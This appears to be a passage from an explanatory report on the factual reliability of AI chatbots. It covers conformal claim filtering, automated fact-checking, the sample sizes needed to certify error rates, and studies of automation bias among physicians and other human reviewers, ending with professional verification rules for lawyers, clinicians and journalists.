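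Mohri and Hashimoto used the method to filter claims from short biographies written by GPT-4. The share of biographies without a false claim rose from about a quarter to about 80%, and about half of the claims remained. The filter removed the date of birth and the award nominations from a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy but kept his profession and his newspaper.

Filtering claims one at a time can also break an argument, for example by deleting a step and keeping the conclusion. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a variant that keeps a claim only if it also keeps the claims supporting it, but this requires knowing which claims depend on which.

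### How much of an answer survives

*Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) tested conformal filtering on a recent model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which searched Wikipedia up to three times before answering. The table shows the results for 60 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches.

| Target | Questions still answered | Claims kept | Fully supported, of answers given |
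|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 100% | 65% |
| 80% | 79% | 63% | 78% |
| 90% | 51% | 36% | 85% |
| 95% | 17% | 11% | 89% |

Without the filter, about 65 of 100 questions get fully supported answers and 35 get answers with at least one unsupported claim. At the 95% target, about 15 get fully supported answers, 2 get answers with an unsupported claim and 83 get blanks. The guarantee counts blanks as successes, which gives a pass rate of about 98%, but only 89% of the answers a reader would see are fully supported.

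The loss was smaller on trivia questions, where 51% of answers remained at the 95% target and 96% of those were fully supported. In an earlier study with older models, *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), Rehman and Yeh found that only 10% of GPT-4o-mini's answers to the Google questions remained at the 95% target, and 72% of those were fully supported.

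A poor scoring method probably explains much of the loss of true claims. Rehman and Yeh scored each claim by how closely its wording resembled the retrieved pages, and a claim with the wrong year can resemble a page almost as closely as one with the right year. A threshold high enough to remove the false claim therefore also removes many true ones. The percentages are rough because the samples are small and each model judged which of its own claims the evidence supported.

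Other methods may discard less of the model's output. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) steers the model towards answers that already meet the threshold, rather than deleting claims afterwards, and reports more useful answers at the same target.

### When new questions differ from the test questions

The guarantee is an average over all questions, so it can fail badly on one subject while holding overall. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) set a single threshold for eight subjects, with the target that 80% of filtered answers would contain only correct claims. For Gemma 3, a small open model, 88% of answers about films met this standard, but only 65% of those about artworks did. The failure rate for artworks was therefore 35%, almost twice the 20% that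 the target allowed.

They then let the threshold vary with the question, using a program that predicts from the question's wording how strict the filter should be. This brought every subject to between 78% and 81%, but both versions removed about 81% of the correct claims.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, set thresholds on one subject and tested them on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. For each multiple-choice question, the method gave a short list of options that was supposed to contain the right one 90% of the time. For all 16 models, the lists contained the right answer well below 90% of the time on some pairs, and for several models this happened on more than half of the pairs. Giving more weight to test questions that resembled the new subject helped, but made the lists longer. This weighting also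 requires a batch of questions from the new subject, though not their answers.

A change of model can have the same effect. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) set the threshold on claims by GPT-4 and applied it to claims by Qwen3-4B. The share of answers with only true claims could then fall below the target, most of all in mathematics. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Including similar falsehoods among the test claims brought the share back to the target but left many more answers empty.

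### Checking claims automatically against sources

A filter of this kind needs only the new claim's score, while an automatic fact-checker searches for further evidence. *EAVer* (2026) describes the usual method, which resembles FActScore's. The checker splits the answer into claims, searches for evidence on each and has a language model judge whether the evidence supports it. Such a check costs little to run, so its value depends mostly on d, the share of errors it catches.

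*Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured this for medical answers. GPT-5.4 compared each claim with ten passages from a collection of 30 million, mostly from medical research and textbooks, and labelled the claim supported, refuted, without evidence or ambiguous. The table compares a strict check, which flags only refuted claims, with a broad one, which flags every claim not labelled supported. For MedExpert, the accuracy of the flags is calculated from the published scores.

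| Claims | Errors caught (strict) | Correct flags (strict) | Errors caught (broad) | Correct flags (broad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedExpert: 540 long answers marked by clinicians | 17% | about 6% | 45% | about 3% |
| MedExpert subset that clinicians double-checked | 26% | 56% | 56% | 47% |
| SciFact: claims that experts wrote from research papers | 81% | 57% | 97% | 36% |

On the full set of long answers, the strict check missed five of every six errors and raised about 17 false alarms for every error it caught. Some of those alarms may have flagged real errors that the clinicians missed, which would help explain the much better figure for the double-checked subset. SciFact is easier because each claim comes from a known paper, and most of those papers are in the collection. A true claim about a dose of 400 mg is harder to confirm if the only relevant passage gives the dose per kilogram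 of body weight.

Better search would help, but it would have to be much better. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) found that checkers were 14 to 22 points more accurate when given the right passages instead of those the search had found. On climate claims from social media, language models were less accurate with passages from a keyword search than with no evidence. The system that did best on SciFact scored 0.70 out of 1 there and 0.31 on the climate claims, so a checker's d on one kind of claim is a poor guide to its d on another.

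Automatic checking works much better when the evidence is already at hand. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested whether numbers in papers written by AI agents could be traced to the evidence behind them. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 97% of the traceable claims, and 89% of the claims it accepted were traceable. When a simpler program with fixed rules also had to accept each claim, 51 of the 52 accepted claims were traceable, but the pair accepted only about half of all traceable claims. The study suggests letting the simple program certify what it can and using the model to sort the rest for human review.

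Suppose the carer runs the strict medical check on her drug dose. With d at 17%, the check cuts her average loss from $200 to $166. That is well worth a few cents, provided false alarms cost little to follow up. But an answer that passes still has about a 0.8% chance of being wrong, roughly 30 times the level at which calling the pharmacist is worth the cost. A cheap check can therefore be worth buying under the cost rule without making the answer safe. A second chatbot has the same limitation to the extent that it repeats the first one's mistakes.

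### How many checked answers it takes

To skip a check safely, someone has to know that p is low, and showing this takes a large sample. If the true error rate is r, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen answers is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for r gives the upper limit on the error rate when the sample contains no errors, which is about 3/n at 95% confidence. A limit of 1% therefore takes about 300 answers, which is where the figure of 300 case summaries came from, and a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000.

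Each error the tester finds raises the number needed:

| Errors found | Upper limit on the error rate | Answers needed to show under 1% | Answers needed to show under 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 470 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 630 | about 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | about 1,050 | about 10,500 |

The tester has to fix n in advance, because adding answers until the result looks good enough will certify bad models too often. A good model can also fail the test. If its true error rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only about a 22% chance of making no errors in 3,000 answers.

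Checking 3,000 answers at ten minutes each takes 500 hours. Calling the pharmacist is worthwhile for the carer if the error rate is above 0.026%, and to rule that out she would have to check about 11,400 answers without finding an error. Hardly anyone could check that many, so she should keep calling.

Missed errors and related claims can also weaken the evidence from a sample. If checkers catch only a share d of errors, finding none in n answers puts an upper limit of 3/(d × n) on the error rate, so checkers who miss half the errors need 6,000 answers instead of 3,000 to reach the same limit. Claims from the same answer tend to be wrong together, so 3,000 claims from 150 long answers provide less evidence than 3,000 claims from separate answers.

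### Why an update or a new kind of question voids the result

The 3,000 answers are evidence only about the system that wrote them. An updated model may have learned different facts or may guess more readily, and the old count doesn't include errors that only the new model makes. Changing the search engine or the developer's hidden instructions can affect accuracy as much as updating the model. The new version may well be better, but there is no longer any evidence for the 0.1% limit.

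Organisations can reduce this problem by using a fixed, dated version of a model, as Rehman and Yeh did with GPT-4o-mini, and retesting before they switch to another. Retesting takes little work if the answers are short, because a program can compare them with answers that people have already checked. But those checked answers can go out of date, and the test questions can leak into a model's training text.

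New kinds of question can push a model's error rate above its certified limit, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a hospital certifies a chatbot on 3,000 questions about adult doses, and later a tenth of the questions it receives are about children's doses. If the chatbot gets 5% of those wrong, its overall error rate is at least 0.5%, five times the certified limit. Including children's doses in the original test would have helped only partly. Even with no errors on 300 such questions among the 3,000, the limit for children's doses alone would still be 1%.

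## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Rules for using AI where mistakes are serious usually require a person to check the answer. The value of that check depends on the share of errors it catches. In the drug example, the call to the pharmacist caught 95% of wrong doses, and a pharmacist can look up the dose herself. Reviewers who read a model's answer and decide whether to approve it have a different task, and in most experiments they let many errors through.

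The main danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the system didn't prompt them to. Most experiments test only errors of commission, although more than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in AI systems' medical advice were omissions.

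### How the same advice helps and misleads

Zhou and colleagues, who found that models made errors even on easy questions, also had people judge the models' outputs. Participants marked each output as correct, incorrect or not really an answer, or said they were unsure. They rarely mistook a wrong answer for a right one on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams, where checking is as simple as seeing that "fee" uses the letters of "efe". In the other areas, people's checking was reliable at hardly any level of difficulty. Participants could tell which questions were hard but didn't reject more of the answers to them. Most participants weren't experts, so the study provides little evidence about professional reviewers.

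Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, measured how a model's advice affects people's fact-checking. They asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each, half of them true, from a collection that people had written to fool fact-checkers. One group saw only the claims. Another also saw an explanation from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) of why each claim was true or false. ChatGPT classified 78% of the claims correctly.

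Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, ran a similar test with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question unaided, the physician saw the answer from a system called CORA and the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. The physician judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change the first answer. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, a model that anyone can download.

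The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions and wrong in the other 92, and the physicians' accuracy in each group can be calculated from the published counts.

| Share of correct decisions | Model right, without its advice | Model right, with its advice | Model wrong, without its advice | Model wrong, with its advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers (Si and colleagues) | 61% | 87% | 49% | 35% |
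| Physicians (Chanda and colleagues) | 73% | 90% | 52% | 34% |

On these figures, the model's advice raises average accuracy if the model is right more than about 35% of the time for the fact-checkers and 53% for the physicians. Almost any current model would exceed both thresholds. But in both studies, when the model was wrong, people did worse after seeing its answer than they did without it, so a rise in average accuracy is not evidence that reviewers catch errors.

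The physicians' final answers were correct in 31 of the 92 cases that CORA got wrong, and wrong in 67 of the 644 that it got right. Their review therefore lowered accuracy to 82.6%, from the 87.5% they would have reached by accepting every CORA answer. They might have done better in a clinic, where they could have looked things up, which the researchers had told them not to do.

### Physicians given faulty advice

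Researchers can test for automation bias most clearly by planting errors in the advice and randomly assigning who sees them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports such a trial, which ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

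Physicians who received sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some faulty ones. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. If these averages cover all six cases, and both groups did equally well on the three with sound advice, then the second group correctly diagnosed about 62% of the cases with faulty advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so physicians who read the faulty advice may have done even worse.

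The trial compared faulty advice with sound advice, so part of the gap comes from losing good advice rather than from being misled. It also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped, but it did not fully protect the physicians from faulty advice.

#### Differences by experience

*Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to standard categories of suspicion. The radiologists were shown suggested categories that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

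| Radiologists | Correct with a right suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists were hardly more accurate than the least experienced when the AI's suggestion was right, but they were correct more than twice as often when it was wrong. A hospital that compared its reviewers only on cases the AI got right would therefore see little reason to prefer the senior ones. Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong in more than half of the cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong.

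*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging decisions, radiology residents with more advanced training were much less prone to automation bias. The study had only 20 residents, so the size of that effect is uncertain.

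#### Two studies with better results

Some reviewers resist wrong advice well. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists reviewed cases with and without an image-reading model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the researchers found only 12 in which a pathologist adopted a wrong suggestion and did worse because of it.

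This result counts against the idea that people stop checking once a system is usually right, since this model was wrong only 2.3% of the time. The experiments described above had error rates of 12.5% or more, partly because researchers need enough errors to study. The pathologists may have done well because they were judging images they were trained to read, but a reviewer checking a model's statement about a drug or a court case usually has to find the evidence.

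*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign that specialists in ordinary clinical work copied a chatbot's assessments of their patients. A program did little better than chance at distinguishing their notes from those of doctors working without the chatbot. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show how many of the chatbot's errors the specialists noticed.

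### When an explanation helps

Many chatbots explain their answers, and reviewers tend to value this. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether explanations help. In its main experiment, 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, after reading a reply from an invented assistant called Theta. Participants didn't know that Theta was wrong half the time. Its replies came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither.

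When Theta was right, adding an explanation raised participants' accuracy from 67% to 78%. When it was wrong, an explanation lowered their accuracy from 22% to 17%. The explanations mostly made people agree with Theta more often, whatever it had answered. (Accuracy was so low partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.)

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that this happens when an explanation is hard to check. Someone who receives a recommendation can accept it, verify it or work out the answer herself. If verifying the explanation takes about as much effort as solving the problem, she gains little by reading it closely and will often accept the recommendation. An explanation reduces overreliance only when it makes verification much easier. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments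 with 731 participants that found this pattern. Under the cost rule, more checks are then worth making because each takes less effort.

Some explanations contain enough information for a reader to catch the error. One of Theta's wrong replies stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Those figures put the share at about half. When an explanation of a wrong answer contradicted itself, 30% of participants answered correctly, compared with 17% when it was consistent. In Si and colleagues' study, a contradiction was also the most common reason fact-checkers rejected ChatGPT's explanation when it was wrong.

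Most factual errors don't become apparent this way. If a chatbot gives the wrong birthday for a town councillor, a further paragraph about her childhood and career gives the reader more claims to verify without helping them check the date.

Citations are explanations meant to make checking easy, but physicians in the CORA study often gave up a correct answer when they thought a cited passage supported CORA's wrong one. In 48 decisions, the physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the cited passages supported CORA's, but in only 8 of the 23 where they judged that at least one did.

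Chanda and colleagues conclude that a passage about the right disease or drug can seem to prove an answer when it doesn't. The numbers are small, and the physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so the answer may have persuaded some of them first and led them to rate the passages more generously. Whether the passages or the answer persuaded them, the physicians had read the sources, as instructions to reviewers often require, and still gave up right answers.

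### What raises detection, and at what cost

The table compares aids that change how often people decide correctly when the model is wrong. The first row comes from *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions that were right 75% of the time. Some designs made people think before they accepted a suggestion, for example by making them wait for it, while others showed it immediately with an explanation.

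| Aid | Correct when the model was wrong | Cost | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making people think first | 27%, against 8% with a plain explanation | People found the system more complex | *To Trust or to Think* |
| Adding links to sources | 32%, against 22% with the answer alone | About 30 seconds per question | *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* |
| Opening a source | 37%, against 24% for those who opened none | About a minute per question | *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* |
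| Reading retrieved passages instead of an explanation | 54%, against 35% | About 90 seconds per claim, and 79% instead of 87% when the model was right | Si and colleagues |
| Reading arguments for both sides | 56%, against 35% with one explanation | 73% instead of 87% when the model was right | Si and colleagues |

#### Forming an answer first

Making people think first more than tripled how often they answered correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong, without lowering their overall accuracy. But people who saw no suggestions got 49% of the same questions right, so the designs that made people think first recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. Participants who trusted the AI more, or liked a design more, tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. An organisation that chose a review tool by asking staff which they preferred could easily pick one that helps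 them catch fewer errors.

Having reviewers answer before they see the AI's advice doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people who assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three versions of this method failed to reduce the effect of biased advice. The physicians in the CORA study also answered first, and they abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted.

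*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared seeing the AI's diagnosis first with giving one's own first, in a randomised trial of 70 American physicians. Those who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 85% and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups did better than the 75% that physicians scored with conventional resources. Physicians who answered first took about a minute longer per case and scored about nine points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI's advice contained no planted errors, so the trial tests the quality of the answers more than the detection of mistakes.

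The study also found that seeing a physician's diagnoses can sway the model's second opinion. Physicians who answered first pasted their own diagnoses into the chat along with the case. Although the researchers had instructed the model to analyse the case independently, its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it hadn't seen them. A reviewer who wants an independent opinion should therefore write down her own answer and keep it out of the chat.

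#### Opening the source

In the experiment with Theta, 189 of the 308 participants never opened any of the linked sources. Those who opened at least one did better, but they chose to do so and may have been more careful people in general. Even they answered correctly on only 37% of the questions Theta got wrong, although the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

Asking ChatGPT follow-up questions rarely changed people's answers in a smaller study in the same paper. Sixteen people used ChatGPT to answer three questions each, then went back to it with suggested prompts such as "I think you are wrong. Try again". The participants kept the same answer in 44 of 47 cases.

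#### Seeing contradictory answers

Si and colleagues had ChatGPT argue both for and against a claim. This removed most of the harm from wrong explanations but also much of the benefit of right ones, because ChatGPT could argue convincingly for the wrong side. With a model that is right 78% of the time, people do about six percentage points better on average with a single explanation, based on the table's figures. Two-sided arguments make more sense where accepting an error is much worse than rejecting a right answer.

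A warning based on other models' ratings can also show reviewers where models disagree. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light warning for each case, based on accuracy ratings from three models of different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

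The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. Using planted errors may also make the method look more effective than it is. Three other models can probably detect a mistake that a researcher has inserted, but they might make the same mistake as ChatGPT when the error is its own, and the light would then be green.

#### Setting time aside

Reviewers need enough time to open sources, but Si and colleagues found almost no correlation between time spent and accuracy (0.099). Among people who saw only ChatGPT's explanation, those who took longer tended to do worse. None of these experiments randomly assigned some reviewers more time, so they don't measure the effect of a longer deadline.

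Managers may also have to show that they care about errors. Axios describes a March 2026 study of service workers in which the main reason for not checking AI output was that nobody was paying attention to the mistakes. An employer could address this by planting known errors among the answers that staff review, as the trials did. If reviewers caught 40 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate would probably lie between 66% and 90%, provided that the planted errors resembled real ones. This estimate would replace a guess at the detection rate, the most uncertain number in the cost rule.

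### What professional rules would catch

#### Lawyers

American lawyers had to check their filings long before chatbots existed. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that her legal arguments have a basis in law. Judges can sanction lawyers who break the rule, as one did in *Mata v. Avianca*. In Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024), the American Bar Association advised that lawyers must also verify the output of AI tools, and that how much they must check depends on the tool and the task.

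If an opinion lets lawyers decide how much to check, they may run only the quick search that exposes invented cases and skip the reading that exposes misdescribed ones. Neither check reveals a relevant decision that the model left out. Sanctions add a deterrent, but only for errors an opponent or judge notices.

#### Clinicians and medical products

The US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical advice software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. This should help them catch a recommendation that the cited evidence plainly contradicts. But the physicians who used CORA could review the basis for its answers, and they still often gave up a right answer when a passage seemed to support a wrong one. Even a clinician who reviews the basis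 for every recommendation may not think of a test that the software failed to recommend.

Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, people who oversee high-risk AI systems should be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output, which the act calls automation bias. But the physicians in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about AI and its limits, and faulty advice still lowered their scores.

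#### Newsrooms

The Associated Press told its journalists in 2023 to treat any generative AI output as unvetted source material. A reporter who follows this rule has to confirm a quotation with the speaker or a recording, which would expose an invented one. Some reporters skip this check. Axios reports that Benj Edwards, a journalist who covered AI, lost his job in 2026 after publishing quotations that an AI tool had made up.

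The rule works less well for a false detail that already appears elsewhere. If a chatbot takes a wrong date from a website, a reporter who looks for confirmation may find the same website, or another that copied it. The rule also depends on the reporter remembering which details came from the chatbot. If she forgets, and a wrong figure is in her notes beside figures she gathered herself, an editor has to check them all to find it.
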